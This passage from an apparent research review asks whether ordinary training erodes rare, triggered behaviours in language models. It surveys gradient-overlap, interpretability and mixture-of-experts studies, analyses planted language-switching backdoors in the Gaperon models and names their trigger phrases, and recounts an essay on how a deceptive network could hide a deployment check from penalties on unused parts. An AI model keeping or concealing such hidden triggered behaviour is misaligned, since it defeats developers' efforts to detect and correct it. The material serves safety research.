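Decay of this kind can matter over a long pre-training run, but it has little effect in fine-tuning, which usually takes fewer steps at a lower learning rate. With the same decay setting, 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 shrink a weight by only about 0.1%. Developers also commonly lower the learning rate during training, which slows the decay further.

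### Why sharing has the opposite effect in biology

Mutations damage a gene that serves only a rarely expressed trait. Sharing the gene with a commonly expressed trait can slow this damage. The main difference in neural networks is that a weight serving only a rarely triggered behaviour has no equivalent source of damage, so it keeps its value until weight decay shrinks it.

| | Used only for the rare trait or behaviour | Also used under common conditions |
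|---|---|---|
| Gene | Mutations accumulate and the trait decays | Selection removes many mutations, and the trait lasts longer if both conditions favour similar values |
| Weight | Almost nothing changes it except weight decay | Updates on common inputs can change it, mostly before the network has fitted them |

Sharing therefore tends to protect a trait in biology, but in a network it tends to expose a behaviour to change. That change won't necessarily remove the behaviour, since the overlap may be positive. Still, the relaxed-selection analogy is misleading about unshared parts. It implies that an unused behaviour will slowly decay, as the Lake Tahoe squirrels' resistance to venom did, but an isolated behaviour in a network may last far longer.

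Noise from random batch sampling is the closest thing to mutation in a network. Mutations affect shared and unshared genes alike, but a batch of common inputs pushes the weights only in directions that change the outputs on those inputs. The noise can therefore damage the parts of a rarely triggered behaviour that are shared with common behaviours, but not the rest.

Freezing the weights specific to a behaviour doesn't fully isolate it, because those weights take their input from shared layers. The behaviour can still fail if training changes how earlier layers represent the trigger or how later layers use the result. How likely this is depends on how strongly training on one kind of input affects behaviour on another, which researchers have measured in ordinary tasks.

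### Early measurements of influence between examples

Fort and colleagues call the alignment of two examples' gradients "stiffness". They trained small image classifiers on four standard datasets and fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At chosen points in training, they froze the weights, computed the gradient for each example, and compared the gradients in pairs. For each pair, they recorded the sign of the dot product and the cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the size of the gradients.

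For the image classifiers, gradients from two pictures of the same class were usually well aligned, so learning one picture helped with the other. Gradients from different classes were not consistently aligned at first, but they became more aligned as the networks learned features useful for several classes. On a dataset with 100 classes, alignment was higher between related classes, although the training labels did not indicate which classes were related.

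Once the networks started to overfit, memorising the training pictures and doing worse on new ones, alignment fell towards zero even within a class. In the fine-tuned BERT model, alignment between classes started negative and rose towards zero. Alignment does not depend on the gradients' size, so this effect is separate from the shrinking of gradients. Late in training, the gradients can be both smaller and less aligned.

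Fort and colleagues also estimated how far apart two pictures of the same class had to be before alignment disappeared, and found that this distance shrank as training went on. Training on common inputs might therefore have little effect on how a network responds to a trigger that looks very different from them, though they measured distance between raw pictures and did not test triggers. They also trained the networks with Adam but compared plain gradients, so their figures don't exactly predict the effect of the actual training steps.

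### Learning dynamics in language models

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, ask how a step on one example changes the probabilities a network gives to different answers on another. For a single prediction, they split the change into three factors:

change in log-probabilities ≈ −η · A · K · G

- **G** is the gap between the network's prediction and the correct answer on the example it is learning.
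- **K** measures how similar the two examples are to the network, using the gradients of its raw scores.
- **A** adjusts for the fact that probabilities must add up to 1.

G corresponds to the error in the linear example, and K corresponds to the overlap of 0.3. Plain stochastic gradient descent follows this formula closely when the steps are small.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate this effect with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A training step on a picture of a 4 also makes the network more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, because the two digits look alike. The same step hardly changes how it classifies a 0. These effects add up over many steps.

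In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) follows these effects over about 1,000 passes through the data. After the first 30 or so, the sizes of K kept changing, but the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed fairly stable. G shrank as the network learned each example, so examples it had mastered had little influence on others. The extra confidence that 4s and 9s gave each other gradually disappeared as training approached convergence, as the linear example suggests it should once the error is gone.

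Ren then applies the method to language models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The models learned from 5,000 prompts paired with preferred answers, and Ren tracked 500 of those prompts to see how the probabilities of different kinds of response changed:

- Rephrased versions of the preferred answer became more likely at first, then less likely.
- Ungrammatical responses became steadily less likely.
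- Preferred answers to other prompts in the training set became more likely throughout, even where they made no sense as replies.

In the last result, as the model learned to answer question B, it also became more likely to give that answer to question A. Ren suggests that this could explain one kind of hallucination. It also shows that indirect effects can strengthen an unwanted behaviour even while the model is improving on its training examples.

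Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland show that when training pushes down an answer that was already unlikely, much of the freed probability goes to whichever answer was most likely before. They call this the squeezing effect, and it helps explain why long DPO runs can make even the preferred answers less likely. So training against bad answers on common inputs may not improve behaviour on rare ones.

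### Whether overlap predicts forgetting

If the gradient-overlap rule is a useful guide over a whole training run, networks should forget most where the overlap is most strongly negative. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) tests this on models from the Qwen and LLaMA families. It takes the questions with negative gradient similarity, ranks them by its strength, and compares the strongest third with the weakest third. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the shares of questions forgotten were:

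| Test | Weakest third | Strongest third |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 1.4% | 48.9% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 20.6% | 62.8% |
| Science (ARC-C) | 1.0% | 23.2% |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 3.7% | 38.1% |

The pattern is clear but far from fully predictive. About half of the MMLU questions in the strongest third survived, and a fifth of the medical questions in the weakest third were lost.

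*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) varies how much two tasks conflict. A simulated network of electrical resistors learned task A and then a second task, which ranged from a copy of A to its exact opposite. When the tasks were identical, their gradients were aligned and the network forgot nothing. When the tasks had opposite targets on the same inputs, the gradients pointed in opposite directions and forgetting was greatest. A task halfway between caused much less forgetting than the opposite one. The paper treats gradient overlap as a local sign of conflict, not as a complete theory of forgetting.

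Both comparisons are correlational. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) instead intervenes by identifying the components that two tasks share, freezing them, and fine-tuning the rest of the model on the first task. This improved performance on the second task by between 2.05% and 84.34% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with gains in every combination of model and task pair. Changes to shared components therefore seem to cause at least some of the interference. However, freezing any part of a model also limits how much training can change the model, which could account for some of the gain.

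Huang and colleagues pre-trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with new tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, and the gradients of different tasks interfered with each other less in these models than in the smaller ones.

This result counts against the objection from shared parameters, because it suggests that training on common inputs disturbs rare behaviours less as models grow. But some interference may remain, and small effects can add up over a long training run. The researchers also made up new tasks for the experiment, and a harmful behaviour that relies on the model's general knowledge or habits might overlap more with ordinary text than these tasks do.

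### Penalising parts that training never uses

If unused parts of a network can hide a behaviour from training, one response is to favour networks that have no unused parts. *Training Trace Priors*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Jermyn, explores this idea. The essay argues that a deceptive model needs machinery to decide when to misbehave and to carry it out. If that machinery had been active in training, the bad behaviour would have raised the loss. Machinery that is never active in training has not been tested, so the essay proposes penalising it.

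Jermyn works with circuits made of logic gates, each of which outputs 0 or 1. These are much smaller than the gate of a triggered behaviour, which may involve many components. The first version of the proposal records how often each logic gate outputs 1 during training and favours circuits whose gates output 1 about half the time. This would discourage sensible designs, for example by penalising a classifier with separate parts for cats and dogs just because the training pictures contained more cats.

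The revised version only requires each logic gate to produce both outputs a minimum number of times during training, so rarely used parts are acceptable if they have been tested. Jermyn compares this to fuzzing, in which software testers run a program on many varied inputs to uncover hidden behaviour. For a neural network, Jermyn suggests strengthening a neuron's outgoing weights the first few times it is active and the first few times it is inactive.

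The main difficulty is that a model could use parts that also do other work to check whether it has been deployed. Jermyn gives the example of a network that has learned to act as an interpreter, running a program in a language of its own. Each layer carries out about one line of the program. If the program contains loops of varying length, the line that checks for deployment runs on a different layer each time. Every part of the network is then used often in training, even though the check never comes out positive there.

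One commenter offers a simpler construction, in which a network contains two mirror-image halves, selects one at random for each input, and discards the output of the other. Whenever a neuron in one half is active, its counterpart is not, so every neuron is active exactly half the time, whatever the network computes. Jermyn agrees but notes that this doubles the size of the circuit, so a penalty on size would discourage it. A version that needs only a few extra gates would be harder to rule out, so Jermyn thinks the priors in the essay provide only a little pressure against deception.

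A network may not need a special mechanism for deceptive behaviour, which could come from applying a familiar procedure to an unfamiliar input. Another commenter imagines a model that has only seen sums of two single-digit numbers in ascending order, such as 3 + 7. Asked for 10 + 2, it answers 12. The input is new, but the model may be using the same procedure it used in training. The two-weight model with inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) is a simple example of the problem, because training on the common input uses both weights fully but does not change the output on the rare one.

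Commenters also discuss weight decay as a simpler way to remove unused parts of a network. Jermyn replies that decay would not remove a check that moved around the network, since each of the weights involved would be useful some of the time. The commenter who raised the idea answers that the machinery for moving the check would also need weights, and asks what in training would cause a network to develop it. Jermyn answers that an interpreter could move the check, and that a network might develop one because it is useful for ordinary tasks.

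The same commenter is more worried about a circuit that improves performance on common inputs and is also deceptive. Decay would not remove it, because the loss on common inputs would keep its weights from shrinking. Gradient descent would have to find another circuit that performed as well or better on those inputs without the deception. The commenter is fairly hopeful that such circuits exist in large networks, but less sure that training would find them.

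## How much of a network different behaviours share

Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, have mostly tested whether ordinary behaviours, such as copying a name or closing a bracket, share parts of a network. Their estimates range from almost complete overlap to almost none, depending on which tasks they compare, whether they count features, attention heads or weights, and how they decide whether a component matters.

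### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what gets worse. Researchers can set a component's output to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or substitute its output on an unrelated input. The choice matters because later layers work with the component's usual range of outputs, so an unusual value can itself cause damage. If ablating a component harms two behaviours, both depend on it in some way.

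In activation patching, a researcher stores a network's activations from a run on one input, then copies some of them into a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Suppose one sentence calls for the name Matthew and an almost identical one calls for Robert. If copying a single attention head's output from the first run into the second shifts the answer towards Matthew, that head influences the choice of name.

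The head might affect the output directly or through later heads. Path patching separates these effects by holding all later components at their original values except the ones under study. Researchers can then work backwards from the output to find a circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out a task.

Ablation and patching can give different results about whether a component matters. Suppose three heads each add 1 to the score of the right answer, which wins if the total is above 1.5. Ablating one head leaves 2, so the answer stays the same and none of the heads appears necessary. Patching in −1 from a run with the opposite answer lowers the total to 1, so the answer changes. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that such cases exist in an idealised model. Studies that ablate only one component at a time can therefore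 miss sharing between behaviours that have backup components.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different ways of corrupting the input and scoring the output in patching experiments could lead to different conclusions about which components matter. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reviews two further problems. Patching can change an answer by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use for it. Also, the layer where patching locates a fact isn't reliably the best one to edit, which is a reason not to use such experiments to predict the effects of training.

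### Features in superposition

A layer with 1,000 dimensions can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but it can have far more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than the layer has dimensions.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this with a small network that compresses five features into two numbers and then tries to recover them. They varied how often the features were absent from the input:

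- When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a direction each and ignored the rest.
- At 80% sparsity, when each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

This packing causes interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active. In a regular pentagon, a feature active at strength 1 also produces readings of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, because those are the overlaps between their directions. A ReLU removes the negative readings. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading would also remove the false readings of 0.31, but it would weaken the true reading to 0.69.

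This filter can fail when several features are active together. If both neighbours of an absent feature are active, their interference adds up to 0.62, and a false reading of 0.31 remains after the subtraction. Rare features are seldom active together, so this error is uncommon among them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reports that, in general, common or important features tend to get cleaner directions, while packing rare or unimportant ones tightly does less harm to the network's performance.

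A feature that detects a rare trigger therefore probably shares its dimensions with many common features. But training on common inputs might change the rare feature little, because when a ReLU filters out interference from a common feature, it also blocks the gradient, as it does for a closed gate.

The protection is incomplete because training can still move the directions of the common features, possibly closer to the trigger feature's direction. The network might then be unable to separate the features without further changes. A common feature may also take over the trigger feature's space, as can happen in Huang and colleagues' model. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

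### Circuits that serve two tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used path patching to compare how GPT2-Medium, an early language model with 384 attention heads, performs two tasks.

In the first task, indirect object identification, the text says that Matthew and Robert are together and that Robert gives a ring to someone, and the model should predict "Matthew". Some heads detect that Robert's name occurs twice. "Inhibition heads" then steer attention away from the repeated name, and "mover heads" copy the other name to the output.

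In the other task, Colored Objects, the prompt lists three objects with their colours, followed by a question about the colour of one of them. The model again detects a repeated word, this time the object's name, and its mover heads copy a colour. But it relies on "content gatherer" heads, which pass on information about the object in the question, rather than on inhibition heads.

The two circuits contained 32 different heads in total, and 25 of them appeared in both. Two random sets of the same sizes would share only about two. Merullo and colleagues also examined two less similar tasks. In Greater Than, the model completes a year so that an event ends after it starts, and in World Capitals, it names a country's capital.

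| Comparison | Components shared | Counted as a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects and Colored Objects | 25 of 32 (78%) | Heads in either circuit |
| Greater Than and Colored Objects | 4 of 18 (22%) | The Greater Than circuit |
| Greater Than and indirect objects | 3 of 18 (17%) | The Greater Than circuit |
| World Capitals and both original tasks | 4 of 16 (25%) | The World Capitals circuit |

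Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because it seemed to call for a similar strategy, so the 78% overlap is not typical of any two tasks. They also acknowledge that there is no settled way to measure how much two circuits overlap. The less similar tasks relied much more on the layers between the attention layers but still reused some general-purpose heads for matching and copying.

The overlap also fell in larger models. In a preliminary comparison, the original tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL. However, several of the heads that GPT2-XL used for indirect objects performed the same kind of operation on Colored Objects without ranking among the most important. Larger networks have more ways to produce the same result, so two tasks can depend on the same kind of operation even when their most important heads differ.

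GPT2-Medium's inhibition heads were also active on Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all the colours and slightly hurt performance on balance. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and one related head to attend to the wrong colours, so that the mover heads would avoid those colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The model already had the components it needed, but they weren't receiving the right signal. A triggered behaviour could also use components that already work on common inputs, with the gate supplying only the missing signal.

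Later work supports partial reuse in some cases. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a study in which the model still used the indirect-object circuit when the prompts changed, but with additional connections. The paper cautions against assuming that a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting.

### Separating weights

Each attention head in GPT2-Medium has about 260,000 weights, so two tasks could use the same head without using the same weights inside it. Learned masks were an early way to look for such differences. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) freezes a trained network and learns which weights to keep for one part of its task, with a penalty that removes any weight the network doesn't need for that part. It then inverts the mask, removing the chosen weights and keeping all the others. If the chosen weights serve only that part, the network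 should fail at it but still do the rest of the task.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to modern language models. It multiplies each weight by its gradient to estimate how much setting that weight to zero would change the loss on harmful answers. The method selects the weights that contribute most to harmful answers, excluding any that matter for a set of harmless tasks. Weights selected for one type of harm, such as writing malware, overlapped substantially with those selected for another, such as giving instructions for physical violence. Their overlap with weights selected for answering trivia questions was close to zero.

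The result concerns only the more specialised weights, because the selection had already excluded weights important for general harmless tasks. A model needs general language ability to write malware, so the result doesn't show that harmful answers and trivia use different networks.

The degree of separation also depends on the behaviour and on training. In a control experiment, Orgad and colleagues could not separate factual knowledge from other abilities in the same way. The weights for harmful answers were easier to separate in models that had received alignment training, which includes teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, than in models that had only been pre-trained. Training can therefore make an unwanted behaviour easier to separate from others even when it doesn't remove it.

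#### Parameter decomposition

Masks keep or remove individual weights, but a network may use many weights together for one operation. Parameter decomposition instead splits all of a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) looks for parts chosen so that the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into subcomponents, each of which detects one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to its output. A second network estimates which subcomponents matter at each position in a text. If its estimates are right, switching off any combination of the remaining subcomponents should hardly change the language model's output.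 During training, they test this with random combinations and with combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

About 10,000 subcomponents were in use across the data, but the average position needed only 205 of them, or 2.1%. Some were specialised, such as one that responds to words like "and" and "or". Others were almost always needed, including a pair that directs attention to recent text. Each of that pair mattered at more than 96% of positions. A rare behaviour could therefore depend on a few unusual subcomponents while also relying on the general ones that nearly every common input uses.

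The decomposition also shows that counting heads can be misleading, because one head may contain parts of many operations and different heads may contain parts of the same operation. In the attention layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, the subcomponents that control attention were typically spread across several heads.

The 2.1% figure probably understates how much of the network each position uses. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents marked as needed, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training computation. A long enough search also found combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal ruined the output. Some subcomponents seemed to serve two unrelated operations, depending on whether the input matched their pattern or its opposite.

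*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a later method that looks only for the parts of a model that process a chosen set of inputs, which takes much less computation than decomposing the whole model. Researchers who know a backdoor's trigger could choose inputs that contain it.

#### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to train networks whose parts are easier to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple programming tasks, such as closing a string with the matching quotation mark.

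The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pre-training loss. Replacing every unit outside a circuit with its average output preserved performance on the task, while removing the units inside it severely reduced performance. For these tasks, at least, ordinary models spread their computation over far more connections than necessary.

Even the sparse models shared components between tasks. Four main components of the string-closing circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the task used only nine of them. Some units also served several purposes, particularly in circuits for harder tasks. The models show that much less entangled circuits are possible, but they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so they are not evidence that normal training produces such circuits.

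Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has one role across all of a model's training data. They removed one weight at a time, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested each rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this recovers most of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers little.

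By the strictest test, 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights sampled in two sparse models had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. The low figures for ordinary models would be expected if most weights serve many purposes. But a weight might also fail the test because its single purpose is hard to describe, or because its effect is too small to measure reliably.

### Networks designed for separation

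If different behaviours share most of an ordinary network, that sharing might be necessary for good performance, or ordinary training might just tend to produce it. Networks whose design or training encourages or enforces separation help to distinguish these explanations.

#### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models partly separate their parameters, since experts that aren't selected for a token get no gradient from it. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, while OLMoE has 64 and uses eight. *OLMoE* (2024) compares how the two models route text from different domains. With uniform routing, each expert would process 25% of the tokens in Mixtral and 12.5% in OLMoE, so only departures from these baselines suggest specialisation.

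Researchers have disagreed about how specialised the experts are. Studies of OLMoE found experts that favour particular domains, whereas Mixtral's routing showed no clear division by subject. Other work attributes routing mainly to individual words or syntax. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) proposes that experts specialise in narrow operations instead of whole subjects. Its examples include an OLMoE expert for legal and patent citations, and experts in early layers that join pieces of words.

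In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied single neurons inside the experts of six models. They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to its layer's output on different kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese, then compared the sets of highest-scoring neurons for each kind.

| Neurons selected in each layer | Overlap expected by chance | Overlap between domains | Overlap within a domain |
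|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1% | 8–13% | 51–68% |
| 6.25% | About 6% | 15–24% | 58–74% |

Different domains used clearly different sets of neurons, but these sets overlapped more than chance would predict, especially among the most important neurons. In the top 1%, the overlap between domains was roughly 8 to 13 times the chance level. The sets also differed depending on whether the text was a multiple-choice question or called for a free answer. For the same subject, the sets for these two formats overlapped by only 35% on average.

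The neurons specific to one domain were concentrated in certain experts, and the router tended to send text from that domain to those experts. But the same experts also contained neurons used for other domains. Experts can therefore be partly specialised, and a rare behaviour wouldn't necessarily have its own expert.

Zhou and colleagues also tracked three model families through training. The ranking of neurons by importance kept changing during pre-training, with median correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between successive checkpoints. In later training phases, the correlations were above 0.99. Later training therefore seems to change little about which neurons do what, although it also tends to be shorter, which may explain part of the difference.

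Dividing a network into experts allows separation, but the amount that training produces varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares routing for Hebrew and English text in two models before fine-tuning. In a Qwen model, 56% of experts had a measurable preference for one language, while in a Nemotron model only about a quarter did.

#### Gradient routing

Developers can also directly choose which weights learn from which data. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by masking gradients so that chosen examples update only one region of the network. For example, developers can try to confine dangerous knowledge to weights that they later remove.

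*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests several versions of this idea by trying to remove knowledge of biology while keeping other knowledge. The original version did not block all updates outside the chosen region, and it slowed learning considerably. A model trained on lightly filtered data reached about the same losses after 20% of its training as the original version did by the end. A newer version, selective gradient masking, gave a better balance between removing biology knowledge and keeping the rest.

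*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies selective gradient masking to a mixture-of-experts model that already contains hazardous knowledge. The method freezes the attention layers and other shared parts and trains only the router and the experts. Hazardous text updates a group of removable experts, while general text updates the original experts with the removable group switched off. According to the paper, the hazardous knowledge in the original experts is then no longer reinforced and decays. If so, this is an example of training on common inputs eroding an unwanted capability.

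These methods show that a network can store much of what it learns in separate weights, so extensive sharing isn't always necessary. However, developers have to label the data and enforce the separation, which is still incomplete. In the mixture-of-experts method, both kinds of text update the router and pass through the same frozen attention layers. Ordinary training has no rule that keeps a triggered behaviour in separate weights, although the gate and the experts' routing may still produce some separation.

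#### The cost of connections

Separation can also develop without anyone assigning weights to tasks. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012) studies simulated networks that evolve by selection. When selection favoured less wiring as well as good performance, the networks became more modular, dividing into groups of units with few connections between the groups, even when the task never changed.

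*The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) reviews an experiment in which networks had to detect objects on the left and right sides of a simple artificial retina. Networks that evolved with a connection cost performed better and were more modular than those that evolved without one. They also adapted faster when the task switched between detecting an object on either side and detecting one on both sides. In one example, they took 12 generations to adapt, compared with 222 for the others. A network that recognises each side separately can keep both detectors and change only how it combines their results.

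Weight decay in ordinary training is not a close equivalent to a connection cost, because it can favour spreading a computation across many connections. If the penalty is the square of each weight, one connection of strength 1 adds a penalty of 1, but two of strength 0.5 add only 0.5 in total. The limit on non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' models is much closer to the connection cost in the evolutionary experiment, and it had a similar effect.

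### Shared components and gradient overlap

The objection from shared parameters needs more than common components. As in the earlier two-weight example, gradients can be unrelated even when two behaviours use the same weights, and in a large network this can happen within a single weight matrix. Let *a* be the activations entering the matrix, and let *d* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient for the weights comes from multiplying every entry of *d* by every entry of *a*. For one position in a common input and one in a triggered input, the gradient overlap in that matrix is

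overlap = (a_common · a_trigger) × (d_common · d_trigger)

For whole texts, one adds up this product over all pairs of positions. Large overlap requires both similar activations entering the matrix and similar corrections to its output. If each has a cosine similarity of 0.1, the cosine similarity of the gradients is 0.01. If either pair of vectors is perpendicular, the overlap is zero. Superposition makes small overlap more likely because it gives different features nearly perpendicular directions in the same layer.

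Ablation also measures the effect of a much larger change than a training step makes. Suppose a head's strength is *k*, and the loss on both common and triggered inputs is (k − 1)². At k = 1, removing the head by setting *k* to 0 raises both losses from 0 to 1, so the head is essential to both behaviours. But both gradients are zero at k = 1, so training on common inputs doesn't change *k*.

Sharing parameters doesn't determine the direction of nonzero gradients. GPT2-Medium's inhibition heads helped with indirect objects but slightly hindered the model on Colored Objects. Training that only strengthened their output could have improved the first task and harmed the second, while training that changed where they attended might have helped with both.

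Finding different components for two behaviours also doesn't show that the behaviours are independent. Comparisons of circuits usually include only the most important components, so two tasks may share many others that each have a small effect. In GPT2-XL, the ten most important heads for the two tasks were all different, but some heads contributed to both. Ablation can also miss a component that a behaviour depends on, because backup components can compensate when it is removed.

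Specialised components with no weights in common may also take their input from the same layers. If two later heads both use a feature that an earlier layer computes, the gradients for that layer can overlap strongly even though the heads' own gradients don't overlap at all. The same applies to experts in a mixture-of-experts model, because their input comes from attention layers that all text passes through.

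## What a trigger uses inside the network

Backdoors allow a more direct test of sharing than ordinary tasks do, because researchers who know the trigger can run the same text with and without it and see which parts of the network respond. The gate and the executing components may differ in how much they share with other behaviours. For example, a network could detect the trigger phrase with parts that do nothing else, then produce the response with parts that it uses all the time.

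### Triggers that change the language

Gaperon is a family of English-French language models whose developers planted two harmless backdoors during pre-training. When an English text contains the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the models continue it in French, and when it contains "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", they continue it in German. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 99%. The models also write French and German without being triggered, so researchers can compare the parts of the network used with and without a trigger.

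In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, using 1,000 English passages. To find the attention heads that respond to a trigger, they ran the passages once with the real phrase and once with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. They then patched the average output of one head at a time from the runs with the real phrase into the runs with the fake phrase, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became.

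To find the heads that the models use for ordinary French, the researchers left out the triggers and patched from runs in which the preceding text was French into runs in which it was English. They did the same for German, Italian and Spanish, and kept the ten heads with the largest effect for each language.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets as the number of items in both divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of ten heads that share *x* of them therefore have an index of *x* / (20 − *x*).

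| Heads compared | Model | Jaccard index | Shared heads out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| French trigger and ordinary French | 8B | 0.33 | 5 |
| German trigger and ordinary German | 8B | 0.43 | 6 |
| Trigger and ordinary language, lowest value | Any size | 0.18 | 3 |
| French trigger and German trigger | 1B | 0.18 | 3 |
| French trigger and German trigger | 8B | 0.33 | 5 |
| French trigger and German trigger | 24B | 0.43 | 6 |

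The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average, and the expected index is below 0.01. Output in Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, relied on many of the same heads as output in French and German. The heads for output language are therefore a normal part of these models, not a product of the backdoors.

The trigger also makes these heads do roughly what they do on ordinary text. Lasnier and colleagues took the head with the strongest overlap in each model and compared its average output after a trigger with its average output on text in the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. The similarity between French and German outputs was closer to zero.

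The network recognises the trigger much earlier. When Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers, they found that information about the trigger collects at its last token within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. Most of the heads with large effects are in the upper part of the network, partly because the study ranks heads by how much they raise the probability of French or German words, which favours heads that help produce the output. The overlap is therefore mainly evidence about the components that carry out the behaviour, and gives little evidence about whether the heads that recognise the Latin phrase have other uses.

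Of each ten trigger heads, four to seven were not among the top ten for ordinary language. These heads might serve only the trigger, or they might rank eleventh or twelfth on ordinary text. The comparison also covers only attention heads and omits the MLP, a block of neurons that is the other large part of each layer.

Switching off the shared heads (ablation) made the models worse at predicting German text than switching off random heads did, with or without the trigger. For French, it had no significant effect in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were pre-trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it. So the shared heads contribute to triggered French, but the larger models can produce it without them.

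### From the Latin phrase to French words

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model, numbered 0 to 31. They describe three stages:

1. **Recognition (layers 3 to 7).** Attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last one. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest account for only 20% to 25% together.
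2. **Transmission (layers 8 to 30).** The signal stays at that last token. The layers in between add little to it, although the attention heads in layer 17 may contribute.
3. **Output (layer 31).** The last MLP turns the signal into a preference for French words. It accounts for about 62% of the effect.

The gate does not require the exact phrase. The trigger still worked at least 96% of the time when its three words were reordered, except that fully reversing them lowered success to 70%. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries nearly disabled it, and the model favoured French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. The early heads seem to assemble each word separately and then detect whether all three are present.

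During the second stage, the signal does not resemble ordinary French. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a layer's activations) to tell French text from English. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer but classified the triggered text as English from layer 17 to layer 26. The signal was still present at the last trigger token, since replacing the activations there with those from a run without the trigger removed about 95% of the effect in each layer tested.

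Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a direction perpendicular to the one for ordinary French. This goes a little beyond their evidence, because they also found that the direction for ordinary French is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so there is no stable direction there for the signal to be perpendicular to. Their finding that the probes failed is better supported.

They also call the last trigger token a bottleneck, because the trigger's whole effect passes through it. This bottleneck is a position in the text, and the network applies the same weights at every position, so it doesn't mean that the trigger has its own weights. Kulumba and colleagues report that the last layer's MLP processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. This adds the MLP, as a shared component that carries out the behaviour, to the heads that Lasnier and colleagues identified.

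#### Features that detect and features that control

Antoun and colleagues studied the same models with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. They searched for features active at the end of the trigger but not on requests for translation or on ordinary pre-training text, some of which is French. They then removed these features from triggered prompts and added them to prompts without a trigger.

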